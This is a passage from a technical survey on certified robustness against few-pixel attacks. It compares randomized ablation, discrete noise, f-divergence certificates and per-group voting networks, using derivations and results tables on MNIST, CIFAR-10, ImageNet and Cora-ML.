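The probability of each region comes from treating the attacked positions as ρ independent draws with three outcomes. For the clean image, the old value has probability κ, the new value has probability β, and the remaining values together have probability (K − 1) × β. For the changed image, the first two probabilities are swapped. The table for one changed value is the case ρ = 1. Merging regions with the same η keeps the certificate tight, because favoring one of them over another would not make the worst-case classifier any worse.

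Bojchevski and colleagues report that their algorithm takes 2.5 milliseconds for ImageNet, compared with four days for the earlier algorithm. They list certified accuracies of 54%, 34%, 24% and 18% at radii 1, 3, 5 and 7 alongside the timings. They give only one setting, κ = 0.2, but these accuracies match the best results that Lee and colleagues obtained over all values of κ. With κ = 0.2 alone, Lee and colleagues obtained 45%, 27%, 21% and 18%. The mismatch doesn't affect the timings.

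Bojchevski and colleagues also drop the requirement that the winner keep an absolute majority, which Lee and colleagues had kept because reliable estimates for every class are hard to get. The multi-class version fills the regions with the winner's votes from the top of the list and the runner-up's from the bottom, and the attack fails if the winner is still ahead. The estimated shares must hold for all classes at once, which makes each estimate a little more conservative, but this version still tended to certify more on binarized MNIST.

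### Different noise for black and white

Bojchevski and colleagues wanted certificates for graphs, where using the same replacement rate for zeros and ones can ruin the data. Cora-ML, a network of 2,810 papers linked by citations, has about six links per paper. Flipping each possible link with a probability of 1% would add about 28 random links to every paper. They therefore flip zeros and ones at separate rates. Their certificate also has separate budgets for zeros that an attacker turns into ones (additions) and ones turned into zeros (deletions). To certify an ordinary L0 radius, it has to cover every way of dividing that radius between additions and deletions.

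Handwritten digits are sparse too, since most pixels are background. On MNIST digits reduced to black and white, Bojchevski and colleagues compared a flip rate of 0.2 for all pixels (discrete noise with κ = 0.8) to separate rates of 0.1 for zeros and 0.2 for ones. The separate rates certified clearly more images against deletions and about as many against additions.

The thresholds for a single change help explain this. With a rate of 0.2 throughout, the label needs a vote share of 0.875 for either kind of change. With the separate rates, it needs 0.889 for one deletion and 0.9375 for one addition. Both thresholds are higher, but the base classifier sees half as many stray dots in the background, so the label can get a larger share of the votes. For deletions, the threshold rises so little that it offsets almost none of the benefit of cleaner images.

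The gain is much larger on sparser data. When Bojchevski and colleagues certified the word lists attached to the papers in Cora-ML, flipping zeros and ones at the same rate of 0.1 gave an average certified radius of about 2. Flipping zeros at a rate of 0.01 and ones at 0.8 raised the radius to 12.7 deletions or 4.9 additions.

### Bounding the change by a single number

We can bound how far the votes move with less computation by summarising the difference between the two sets of copies in one number. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) does this for any kind of noise. An f-divergence is defined by a convex function f with f(1) = 0. It is the average, over the clean image's copies, of f applied to the ratio of the copy's probability under the changed image to its probability under the clean image. If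 the two images produce each copy with the same probability, all the ratios are 1 and the divergence is 0.

A classifier that reduces each copy to a label cannot increase the divergence. So if the copies from x and x′ have a divergence of at most τ, the vote shares on the two images also have a divergence of at most τ. Computing the certificate means finding the worst set of vote shares within that limit. The only three unknowns are the new shares of the winner, the runner-up and all other labels together, and a standard convex optimisation finds them quickly.

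How much this loses depends on f. For the black-and-white pixel with κ = 0.8, the tight threshold is 0.875. Three choices of f give the following:

| Divergence | f(u) | Vote share needed for one changed pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | \|u − 1\|/2 | impossible |
| Kullback–Leibler | u × ln u | 0.950 |
| Hockey-stick with t = 4 | max(u − 4, 0) | 0.875 |

Total variation is useless here because it equals 0.6, and subtracting that from any vote share leaves less than one half. For the 256-level example with κ = 0.1, it gives exactly the tight threshold of 0.596, so its usefulness depends on the kind of noise.

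The result in the hockey-stick row holds because no copy is more than four times as likely to come from the changed image as from the clean one. The other labels can therefore at most quadruple their combined share, so a share below 12.5% on the clean image stays below 50% on the changed one.

The last row is tight because hockey-stick divergences with well-chosen values of t always recover the tight certificate, while most other divergences do not. Dvijotham and colleagues proved this, as *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* recounts. Hockey-stick divergences are hard to compute. Other families are easier because their values for independent positions add up, so the value for ρ changed pixels is ρ times the value for one.

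In the comparison by Bojchevski and colleagues, the f-divergence certificate took 28 milliseconds on ImageNet. It reached certified accuracies of 36%, 22% and 14% at radii 1, 3 and 5, and nothing at radius 7, well below the tight certificate. They copied these figures from the original papers, so some of the gap may come from differences between the networks. But their own certificate is faster and tight, so there is little reason to use the f-divergence certificate for discrete noise on images.

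The approach is more useful when the noise has several layers. The 2026 framework protects against attackers who tamper with training data as well as test images. It draws random subsets of the training set and then adds noise to the features and labels, which makes the likelihood regions very hard to list. Its hockey-stick formulas exactly reproduce the certificates of BagFlip, an earlier defence that combines random subsets with discrete noise. The formulas also need much less computation when the attacker may change only a few values per example, because the amount of computation depends on that number instead of the size of the image.

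### Certified accuracy on digits and photographs

Lee and colleagues tested discrete noise on MNIST digits reduced to black and white. If this reduction is part of the classifier, the guarantee also covers attacks that change grey values, since changing one grey pixel flips at most one black-and-white pixel. The base classifier was a small four-layer network trained on noisy digits. They used 5,000 validation images to choose κ = 0.8 from seven candidates, then certified 10,000 test images.

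For comparison, Lee and colleagues used Gaussian noise and the L2 certificate of Cohen and colleagues. Flipping ρ black-and-white pixels moves an image by an L2 distance of √ρ, so an L2 radius of √ρ certifies ρ pixels. If Gaussian noise with σ = 0.59 is added to a black-and-white pixel and the result is rounded to the nearer colour, the pixel keeps its colour with probability 0.8, just as it does under the discrete noise. Both certificates therefore apply to the network trained on discrete noise. Lee and colleagues trained a second network on the Gaussian noise without rounding.

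| Changed pixels (ρ) | Share needed, discrete certificate | Share needed, Gaussian certificate | Certified accuracy, discrete noise | Same network, Gaussian certificate | Network trained on Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.954 | 92.1% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| 2 | 0.969 | 0.991 | 77.4% | 55.7% | 70.1% |
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.998 | 53.9% | 27.2% | 46.4% |
| 4 | 0.993 | 0.9996 | 52.4% | 11.9% | 25.2% |
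| 5 | 0.997 | 0.99992 | 35.7% | 2.1% | 7.8% |
| 6 | 0.999 | 0.99998 | 20.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 0.9997 | 0.999996 | 9.7% | 0% | 0% |

The median certified radius with discrete noise is 4 pixels. Certified accuracy hardly falls between 3 and 4 pixels because the share required by the certificate rises only from 0.9922 to 0.9928. The zeros in the Gaussian columns arise similarly, because six pixels require a share of 0.99998, which no sample of 100,000 copies can establish.

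The Gaussian certificate must hold for classifiers that see the exact noisy values, including how far the noise has moved a pixel from black or white. The discrete certificate must hold only for classifiers that see the rounded pixels, so it can give a stronger guarantee from the same votes. The network trained on unrounded noise makes up part of the difference, presumably because the extra detail helps it recognise digits.

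For ImageNet, Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard network of 50 layers, and certified every hundredth validation image, 500 in all. The radii count channel values, and the table gives certified accuracy in per cent:

| κ | ρ = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.6 | 41.2 | 38.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 65.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 | 33.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
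| 0.3 | 59.2 | 51.6 | 31.4 | 30.0 | 27.4 | 23.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 52.4 | 44.8 | 39.4 | 27.0 | 21.8 | 21.2 | 19.0 | 17.6 |
| 0.1 | 35.0 | 31.4 | 28.2 | 24.8 | 21.2 | 18.2 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| Best Gaussian | – | 37.2 | 29.2 | 22.6 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 15.4 | 13.8 |

Lee and colleagues' main results use the best κ at each radius: 53.8% at radius 1, 39.4% at radius 2, 33.8% at radius 3, down to 17.6% at radius 7. No single classifier achieves all of these. The one with 53.8% at radius 1 certifies nothing at radius 4, and the one with 17.6% at radius 7 gets 44.8% at radius 1. The Gaussian figures are also the best at each radius, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

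An attacker who recolours a pixel can change all three channels, so the column for 3 covers one whole pixel. At best, 33.8% of the photographs have a correct label that no change to any single pixel can alter. For two pixels, the figure is 19.0%.

The large drops within a row follow from the thresholds. As long as most copies replace all the attacked values, the two images look alike on many copies even to the worst-case classifier, and the threshold stays moderate. With κ = 0.4, one attacked value disappears from 60% of the copies, and the label's required share is 0.898. Two attacked values both disappear from only 36%, and the required share rises to 0.998. For three it is 0.999, so few further images lose their certificate. With κ = 0.2, the required share for two changed values is only 0.854, so the noisier classifier overtakes the others at radius 2 although it starts with lower accuracy.

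One of the three reviewers of Lee and colleagues' paper found the experiments thorough and the Gaussian baseline relevant, but the other two questioned the comparison. One called the baseline too weak and asked for a comparison with other L0 defences, even ones without a proof. The other said that noise designed for L0 attacks ought to beat noise designed for L2. Both objections are fair. The MNIST experiment shows that a certificate fitted to the noise can prove much more robustness for the same network, but it can't show how well discrete noise defends against few-pixel attacks.

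### Tight for all networks, loose for one

Because black-and-white digits allow so few single-pixel changes, Lee and colleagues could also test the certificate against the truth. A digit has 784 possible one-pixel changes and 306,936 possible two-pixel changes. They searched all of them and counted the images whose label was correct and survived every change:

| Changed pixels | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under exhaustive search |
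|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 77.4% | 92.6% |

The certificate fails to certify few of the images that are robust to a one-pixel change, and about one in six of those robust to a two-pixel change. The search can't go much further, since there are already 80 million ways to change three pixels in each digit.

This gap is compatible with a tight certificate, because tightness only requires that some base classifier with the same vote share fail just beyond the certified radius. Such a classifier bases its answer on the pixels that the attacker changes, like the one above that answers "7" according to the colour of a single pixel. A network trained on noisy digits relies on whole strokes, so two altered pixels shift its votes much less. The certificate can't account for this difference, because the only information it uses about the network is one vote share.

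Lee and colleagues use decision trees, which classify by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, to show how much knowing a classifier's structure can improve the certificate. They trained trees that use each feature at most once on a dataset of 1,513 molecules, each described by 1,024 yes-or-no features. For such a tree, the worst attack can be computed exactly. Starting from the leaves, the algorithm computes the lowest vote share an attacker can force at each question, trying every way to divide the budget between the two branches below. The exact worst-case share differed from the general bound by an average of 0.358 for one changed feature and 0.402 for two, on a scale from 0 to 1. No comparably simple recursion exists for deep networks, whose units all draw on the same pixels, so the general bound has to be used for them.

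## Choosing between hidden pixels and random ones

A tight certificate gives the largest radius that can be proved from a given vote share, but the vote share depends on the evidence available to the base classifier. A scheme that leaves clearer evidence in each copy gets more correct votes, so it can certify more images even when its certificate requires a larger share. Ablation beats discrete noise in this way on photographs, but the results are much closer on binary data.

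### Noise as ablation with the gaps filled in

Lee and colleagues remark that their noise combines a yes-or-no draw with a uniform one. With a small adjustment, the same idea turns discrete noise into a form of ablation. The derivation is made here and does not come from the papers. Take an image whose values each have K + 1 possible levels, and make a copy in two steps:

1. Keep each value independently with probability κ − β, and otherwise hide it.
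2. Fill every gap with a value drawn uniformly from all K + 1 levels, the original one included.

Step 1 hides a value with probability 1 − κ + β. Since κ + Kβ = 1, this is (K + 1)β, so step 2 produces each level with probability β. The original value also survives step 1 with probability κ − β, so its total probability is (κ − β) + β = κ. These are the probabilities of discrete noise. The construction requires κ to be at least β, as it was in all of Lee and colleagues' experiments.

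For black-and-white pixels with κ = 0.8, step 1 hides 40% of the pixels and step 2 sets each hidden pixel to black or white by a coin toss. Half of the tosses restore the right colour, so 80% of all pixels end up correct.

A classifier of ablated copies can therefore imitate any classifier of noised copies by filling the gaps at random and labeling the result as the other classifier would. Each label then gets the same vote share on every image as it would from the other classifier. The proof for ablation still holds, because identical ablated copies have the same chance of getting each label. A network can also use the locations of the gaps. So the best classifier of ablated copies gives correct labels at least as large an average vote share as the best classifier of noised copies, although training may not find it.

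For an equal vote share, however, the noise certificate is at least as large as the certificate for ablation with keep probability κ − β. A classifier of noised copies behaves like a classifier of ablated copies that fills the hidden pixels with random values and discards their locations. The noise certificate only has to hold for classifiers of this restricted kind, while the ablation certificate has to hold for all classifiers of ablated copies.

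How much larger it is depends mainly on the number of levels:

| Levels per value | κ | Matching ablation keeps | Changed values | Share needed, noise | Share needed, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 60% | 1 | 0.875 | impossible |
| 2 | 0.529 | 5.7% | 8 | 0.625 | 0.877 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 9.6% | 1 | 0.596 | 0.596 |
| 256 | 0.2 | 19.7% | 2 | 0.854 | 0.855 |
| 256 | 0.2 | 19.7% | 3 | 0.979 | 0.982 |

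With black-and-white pixels and κ = 0.8, noise can certify one flip, while ablation that keeps 60% of the pixels can't certify any. Every visible pixel in an ablated copy is genuine, so the worst-case classifier can change its answer whenever the attacked pixel is visible. Under noise, the attacked pixel often shows its old colour by chance, so a classifier that relies on it makes mistakes that help the defender. With 256 levels, a random value matches the old one only once in 256 times, and this advantage almost disappears.

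This is consistent with a theorem in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, which compares masking words with replacing them by random ones. For the same vote share and the same probability of altering each word, random replacement never gives a smaller radius than masking, and the difference shrinks to zero as the vocabulary grows. The derivation above is slightly stronger because it compares noise with an ablation scheme that keeps a little less than κ.

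The theorem assumes that both methods get the same vote share, which may not hold in an experiment. The same paper certifies detectors of harmful requests on 50 prompts, altering each token (a word or part of a word) with probability 0.1. The detector built on the language model Llama-3-8B had an average certified radius of 1.82 tokens with masking and 1.54 with random replacement. For one built on GPT-4o, the figures were 2.00 and 2.02. The theoretical advantage of random replacement was too small to give it the larger radius for both detectors.

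### What the missing marks cost in bits

Levine and Feizi estimated how much information a base classifier loses when it can't tell genuine pixel values from random ones. They calculated the mutual information between an image and its ablated copy, which is the average number of bits the copy reveals about the image.

The comparison uses the dimensions of ImageNet, with 150,528 channel values of 256 levels each. Discrete noise with κ = 0.1 needs a vote share of 0.596 to certify against one changed value. For the same share and radius, ablation can retain 14,521 values, or 9.6% of the total. This fraction equals κ − β, so the comparison matches the two schemes in the same way as the derivation above.

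Each retained value provides 8 bits, which gives 116,168 bits per ablated copy. For a noised copy the formula is

d × (log₂(K + 1) + κ log₂ κ + (1 − κ) log₂((1 − κ)/K)),

or about 50,590 bits. Per value, ablation provides 0.77 bits and noise 0.34. The difference is what the marks add: once the classifier knows which values are genuine, it no longer has to treat each one as probably false.

The calculation assumes that images are uniformly distributed, so every combination of pixel values is equally likely. Almost all such images look like static, and Levine and Feizi say that the assumption is obviously untrue in image classification. Both figures are upper limits, because uniformly distributed images maximise the information that either kind of copy can carry. Real photographs provide less because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so retained values partly repeat one another. But this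 similarity also makes a random value in a patch of blue sky stand out as false.

The ratio of more than two to one therefore can't be carried over to photographs, but the direction of the difference can, because filling gaps with random values never adds information about the image. Levine and Feizi also show an MNIST digit that keeps 85 of its 784 pixels. The digit is much harder to make out when random values fill the gaps than when a separate code marks them.

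### Results on digits and photographs

Levine and Feizi compared the median certified radii of the two methods, each at the best setting its authors had tested. The medians were 8 pixels for ablation and 4 for discrete noise on MNIST, and 16 and 1 on ImageNet. Both comparisons need some correction.

The ImageNet figures are in different units, 1 channel value and 16 pixels. A guarantee for 16 pixels also covers any 16 channel values, so the comparison is at least 16 to 1 in channel values. It is 16 to 0 in pixels, because Lee and colleagues could certify only 33.8% of the photographs against changes to three channel values, the number in one pixel.

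On MNIST, Lee and colleagues used black-and-white digits, while Levine and Feizi kept the shades of grey. The noise certificate has its largest advantage on black-and-white pixels, so this difference probably doesn't explain why noise did worse.

Tuning might explain part of the difference. Lee and colleagues chose κ = 0.8 by the average radius on validation images, but they computed that radius with the weaker Gaussian certificate. Another κ might have suited their own certificate better. Levine and Feizi chose k by the median radius on the test images, which slightly favours ablation, although neighbouring values of k were only one pixel worse.

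The smallest κ that Lee and colleagues tried was 0.72. Noise that matches ablation with 45 retained pixels has κ = 0.529 and needs a vote share of only 0.625 to certify 8 pixels. But 47% of the pixels in each copy would have the wrong colour. The information formula limits such a copy to about 1.9 bits, but identifying one of ten equally likely digits takes 3.3 bits. The base classifier would often be wrong, though this alone doesn't rule out a vote share of 0.625 on many digits. An intermediate κ might also do better than 0.8.

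Lee and colleagues also sampled more copies and used a stricter confidence level than Levine and Feizi did in their main experiments. Levine and Feizi repeated their certification with Lee and colleagues' settings, and neither median changed.

Jia and colleagues ran ablation, discrete noise and Gaussian noise on 500 test images from each of two colour datasets. They counted whole pixels throughout, so discrete noise had to certify three channel values for each pixel. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent:

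| Dataset and method | 1 pixel | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ablation with bounds on all labels | 74.6 | 71.8 | 69.0 | 66.0 | 63.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ablation with a bound on the winner only | 70.4 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 64.6 | 61.0 |
| CIFAR-10, discrete noise | 18.8 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 11.8 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, ablation with bounds on all labels | 63.4 | 62.8 | 61.8 | 61.6 | 60.8 |
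| ImageNet, ablation with a bound on the winner only | 60.2 | 60.0 | 59.6 | 58.8 | 58.6 |
| ImageNet, discrete noise | 33.8 | 19.6 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian noise | 22.6 | 15.2 | 12.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 |

Lee and colleagues' certificate uses only the winning class's vote share, so the fair comparison is with the second ablation row for each dataset. At one pixel, this comparison lowers ablation's lead over discrete noise from 55.8 to 51.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and from 29.6 to 26.4 on ImageNet. The settings put ablation at a disadvantage because Jia and colleagues used a single k for each dataset (50 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet) but reported the best of five noise levels at each radius for the other two methods.

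The values in the ablation rows barely change with radius because certification at these radii requires only a small majority of the votes. With 1,000 retained pixels on ImageNet, the winning label needs about 52% of the votes to certify one pixel and less than 60% to certify five. With discrete noise at κ = 0.2, it needs about 98% to certify one pixel.

Much of that burden comes from replacing the three channels independently. If an attacker recolours a pixel, a noisy copy removes the change completely only if it replaces all three values. Noise that gave the whole pixel a random colour would remove the change in one draw. With κ = 0.2, certifying one pixel would then require a share of 0.700 instead of 0.979. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Jia and colleagues tested this version. Their results show that ablation does far better than the published form of discrete noise, but not how much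 of the advantage comes from marking which pixels are hidden.

The accuracies before any attack suggest that the marks matter too. With κ = 0.1, about 9.6% of an ImageNet photograph's values are genuine as the derivation defines it, and the correct label has a provable majority for 35.0% of the photographs. Ablation keeps only 2% of the pixels, yet the correct label is certified against one changed pixel for 60.2% of the photographs. Both experiments used a ResNet-50, but this comparison doesn't isolate the marks either, because the test images may differ and an ablated copy shows all three channels of a retained pixel together.

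### A near tie on sparse features

Bojchevski and colleagues compared ablation with discrete noise on Cora-ML, a citation network of papers. A graph neural network classified each paper, and the attacker could alter the yes-or-no entries recording which words each paper contains. For each scheme, they used the strongest randomization that kept accuracy reasonable. Discrete noise with a flip rate of 0.1 gave an average certified radius of 2.03, and ablation that retained a fifth of the entries gave 2.01.

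The derivation helps explain how such different settings can give nearly the same radius. A flip rate of 0.1 is equivalent to hiding 20% of the entries and replacing each hidden one with a coin toss. Ablation has to hide far more, because at 20% it could not certify a single change, and even at 80% its radius can't exceed 3. Noise has no such limit, but it needs a vote share of 0.944 to certify one change, 0.994 for two and 0.9993 for three. In this experiment, noise's stronger certificate roughly offset ablation's advantage of showing the classifier which entries are genuine.

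The result comes from one type of network on one dataset, and two classifiers with "reasonable" accuracy could still differ in how accurate they are. Scholten and colleagues mention that in earlier work on classifying 3D point clouds, Liu and colleagues tried ablating individual attributes and found that their own method, which adds noise, did better.

On Cora-ML, both schemes did much worse than noise with separate flip rates for zeros and ones, which certified an average of 12.7 deletions or 4.9 additions. Bojchevski and colleagues also tested noise that turns ones into zeros with probability 0.8 but never creates a one. The ones in a copy are then all genuine, like retained pixels under ablation, while a zero may be genuine or the result of a deletion. This raised the average to 18.66 deletions but lowered it to 2.14 additions. An added one survives in 20% of the copies, so at most 3 additions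 can be certified, the same limit as for ablation with a fifth of the entries retained, but there is no such limit on deletions.

### Whether ablation sacrifices tightness

Bojchevski and colleagues write that Levine and Feizi's certificate sacrifices tightness for speed. Jia and colleagues later proved that the certificate is tight for the top label, which settles the question for ablated copies.

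The criticism would be correct if someone applied the ablation bound to noised copies. The bound is valid for them, as the derivation shows, but it can be very loose. For black-and-white pixels with κ = 0.8, it certifies nothing, while the tight noise certificate can certify one flip. The bound is loose there because it also covers classifiers whose input shows which pixels are genuine, and noised copies don't show this.

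*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) raises a similar objection to masking in text, where attackers append tokens to a prompt. It calls the bounds for masking degenerate because the likelihood ratio takes only two values, and it uses random replacement instead to get stronger certificates. If m is the probability of masking a token and the attacker controls n tokens, a masking certificate requires a vote share of at least 1 − mⁿ, which quickly approaches 1 as n grows.

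At an equal vote share, random replacement gives the stronger certificate. Masking has to meet a stricter requirement, but it can make up for this by winning more votes. Having only two likelihood ratios doesn't make its bound loose, because the ratios reflect what the copies reveal. Scholten and colleagues describe the underlying difference as one of coverage, since ablation never runs the base classifier on the entire input space.

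### Which scheme to use

For greyscale or colour images, ablation is the better choice when an attacker can set whole pixels to any value. With 256 levels and the same fraction of genuine values, the noise certificate lowers the required vote share by at most 0.003 in the examples above, so even a small gain in votes from marking which pixels are hidden outweighs it. Ablation also does much better in the measured results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

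For binary data, it makes sense to train a classifier for each scheme, tune both on validation data and compare their certified accuracies at the radius that matters. Comparing them at the same retained fraction would be misleading, because ablation usually has to hide much more of the input. If most entries are zeros, it also makes sense to include noise with separate flip rates for zeros and ones, which is likely to have the highest certified accuracy.

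Some classifiers cannot accept a code for a missing value, so a program may fill hidden values with uniformly random ones instead. If it hides each value independently, this is the same as adding noise, and the program should use the noise certificate. If it keeps each value with probability q, the matching noise setting is κ = q + (1 − q)/(K + 1). The resulting radius is never smaller than the one from the ablation formula, and it can be much larger for black-and-white pixels.

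## Encoding missing pixels and training the base classifier

The base classifier has to label a digit from 45 scattered pixels out of 784, or a photograph from 2% of its pixels, and the visible positions change with every ablated copy. Standard image networks can do this if they are trained on ablated images and hidden pixels have a numerical code that the networks can distinguish from visible pixels. A poor code or weak training reduces the certified radius but doesn't invalidate the certificate.

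### A code that no colour shares

Convolutional networks take a complete grid of numbers, so hidden pixels need a value too. Zero normally means black, so a hidden pixel encoded as zero would look the same as a visible black one. This would lose useful information on MNIST, where digits are white strokes on a black background. A black centre favours "0" over "8", for example, but the network couldn't tell a black centre from a hidden one. In a digit whose strokes cover a fifth of the image, about 36 of the 45 retained pixels would look the same as hidden ones.

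Levine and Feizi avoid this by doubling the channels. A grey value s between 0 and 1 becomes the pair (s, 1 − s), and NULL becomes (0, 0):

| Pixel | Code | Sum of the two values | Straight-line distance from NULL |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Mid-grey | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.71 |
| Black | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| NULL | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The encoding was meant to place NULL equally far from every colour, so that nothing in it would lead the network to treat NULL as more like one colour than another. It does this if distance is measured as the sum of the absolute differences, which is 1 for every shade. In straight-line distance, mid-grey is somewhat closer to NULL than other shades are.

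The second channel lets the network distinguish black pixels from hidden ones starting in the first layer, where each unit sums weighted pixel values from a small window. With a single channel and weight a, a visible pixel of value s contributes a × s, so a black pixel contributes nothing, just like a hidden one. With weights a and b on the two channels, a visible pixel contributes a × s + b × (1 − s), so a black pixel contributes b, while a hidden pixel still contributes nothing.

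Colour images get six channels: red, green, blue, 1 − red, 1 − green and 1 − blue. Pure red is (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1), black is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), and NULL is six zeros. The six values sum to 3 for every colour.

On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi first rescale each colour channel to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so channel values are no longer all equally far from NULL. A value at the mean becomes (0, 1), at a summed distance of 1 from NULL. A value two standard deviations above the mean becomes (2, −1), at a distance of 3, and a value two standard deviations below becomes (−2, 3), at a distance of 5. NULL remains distinct because each visible pair still sums to 1.

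A separate channel that marks the hidden pixels would encode the same information in four channels instead of six. Scholten and colleagues use such a channel in hierarchical smoothing, which adds noise to randomly selected pixels instead of hiding them. Their proof relies on this extra channel, which marks the selected pixels.

### Why mean grey works almost as well

Levine and Feizi also tried a simpler encoding, which gives every hidden pixel the mean value of the training images. Compared with doubling the channels, this lowered the smoothed classifier's accuracy on MNIST with k = 45 from 96.72% to 96.27%, and the median certified radius from 8 pixels to 7. On CIFAR-10 with k = 75, accuracy fell from 78.25% to 77.71%, and the median radius stayed at 7 pixels.

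A small change in vote shares can lower the MNIST median by one pixel. Certifying 8 pixels takes a vote share of 0.878, so the median falls below 8 as soon as slightly fewer than half of the images reach that share. Levine and Feizi report one result per encoding and no spread over repeated training runs, so chance may explain part of these small differences.

Encoding missing pixels as mean grey works because few pixels in the original images have that value. On MNIST the mean is a dark grey, while most pixels are close to black or white. On CIFAR-10 it is one of 16.8 million possible colours. Since more than nine tenths of each copy has this value, a network can easily learn to recognise it.

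The mean code should therefore fail on images where many real pixels are close to the mean, such as X-rays with a flat grey background, though Levine and Feizi did not test such a case. Jia and colleagues list the median as another possible code. It would be a bad choice for MNIST, where the median is black because more than half of the pixels are black. An attacker can paint pixels in the code's colour to make them look hidden, but the certificate already covers this.

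### Training on random subsets

Levine and Feizi train the base classifier on single ablated copies instead of training the vote as a whole. This suits the certificate, because the base classifier's accuracy on random copies of the test images is also the correct label's average vote share. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a minibatch, a small group of training images.
2. Draw one random set of k positions and hide every other pixel in all the images of the minibatch.
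3. Encode the copies, let the network label them, and adjust its weights to reduce the error.
4. Draw a new set for the next minibatch.

Using one set for the whole minibatch saves time, and each image still gets a uniformly random set. During certification, however, each copy of an image needs its own draw because the confidence calculation assumes independent votes. Training and testing use the same k, so each k needs its own network.

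Levine and Feizi use ordinary networks. The MNIST network has two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. They use ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 for ImageNet, changing only the number of input channels.

| Setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the training set | 400 | 400 | 36 |
| Images per minibatch | 128 | 128 | 256 |
| Learning rate (passes) | 0.01 (200), 0.001 (200) | 0.01 (200), 0.001 (200) | 0.1 (21), 0.01 (10), 0.001 (5) |
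| Penalty on large weights | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| Random changes to training images | none listed | crops, flips | resizing, crops, flips |

The MNIST network trains on about 188,000 of the 4 × 10⁷³ possible sets of positions, so it must learn to classify images with sets that did not appear in training.

### Memorising images from fragments

Fresh subsets ought to make memorisation difficult, since the network almost never gets the same copy twice. Levine and Feizi were surprised to find severe overfitting on CIFAR-10 all the same. The table gives the base classifier's accuracy on single ablated copies, in per cent:

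| k | ResNet18, training | ResNet18, test | ResNet50, training | ResNet50, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 83.16 | 57.72 | 83.89 | 57.58 |
| 50 | 96.63 | 68.29 | 96.91 | 69.45 |
| 75 | 99.33 | 74.08 | 99.09 | 75.22 |
| 100 | 99.76 | 77.88 | 99.66 | 79.54 |
| 125 | 99.91 | 80.48 | 99.78 | 81.83 |
| 150 | 99.95 | 83.16 | 99.92 | 84.43 |

This is less surprising given how often each pixel appears during training. With k = 75, each training image appears 400 times with about 7% of its pixels showing, so the network receives each pixel about 29 times, though never the complete image at once.

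ResNet50 did slightly better than ResNet18 on test images for every k above 25, even though a larger network might be expected to memorise more. Levine and Feizi still used ResNet18 for the certificates, because running ResNet50 on 10,000 copies per image would have taken much more computation for a gain of one to two percentage points.

The gap between training and test accuracy matters most at large radii. With k = 75, the majority condition requires a vote share of 0.914 for 7 pixels, 0.957 for 8 and 0.997 for 9, and no vote share is high enough to certify 10. The correct label's share averages 0.9933 on the training images, so at most 16% of them can have a share below 0.957; otherwise the average would be lower. If the network did as well on the test images, at least 84% of them would qualify for a radius of 8, but fewer than half do.

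Better generalisation at k = 75 could therefore greatly raise certified accuracy at 8 pixels, but it could raise the median only from 7 pixels to 8 or 9. There is more to gain when fewer pixels are retained. At k = 25, the ceiling is 27 pixels, and training and test accuracy are 25 points apart.

### Networks built for particular pixels

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) presents the most successful alternative. It divides the pixels into fixed groups that don't overlap and trains a small network on each group, instead of one network for all subsets. It uses 115 networks with about 9 pixels each for CIFAR-10, and 60 networks with about 13 pixels each for MNIST. It sets hidden pixels to zero, which does no harm here because each network always receives the same positions.

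A changed pixel can alter only one network's vote, so the certified radius under a simple vote is half the winner's lead, rounded down. Hammoudeh and Lowd also use a run-off, in which every network chooses between the two labels with the most votes. This makes use of networks that had voted for some other label. They compared both versions with randomized ablation, which they ran again with Jia and colleagues' certificate and fewer retained pixels than Levine and Feizi had used:

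| Dataset | Ablation, median radius | Simple vote, median radius | Run-off, median radius | Accuracy, ablation | Accuracy, run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 64.7% | 62.4% |
| MNIST | 10 | 9 | 12 | 93.1% | 87.2% |

The larger radii must come from the votes themselves and from how the run-off counts them, because the bound is slightly weaker than ablation's. Thirteen changed pixels can affect 13 of the 115 networks, or 11.3% of the votes, while Δ for 13 changed pixels under ablation with 9 retained pixels is 10.9%. With the simple vote, the fixed networks' radius is one pixel larger than ablation's on CIFAR-10 and one pixel smaller on MNIST, so the run-off accounts for much of the improvement.

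The certified accuracy also depends on which pixels each network gets. With 25 networks on CIFAR-10, Hammoudeh and Lowd certified 53.0% of the images at 8 pixels when each group was spread evenly over the image, compared with 42.5% for random groups. Evenly spread pixels are less redundant, so they provide more information. Randomized ablation can't use evenly spread pixels with its current formula for Δ, which assumes that all sets of k positions are equally likely.

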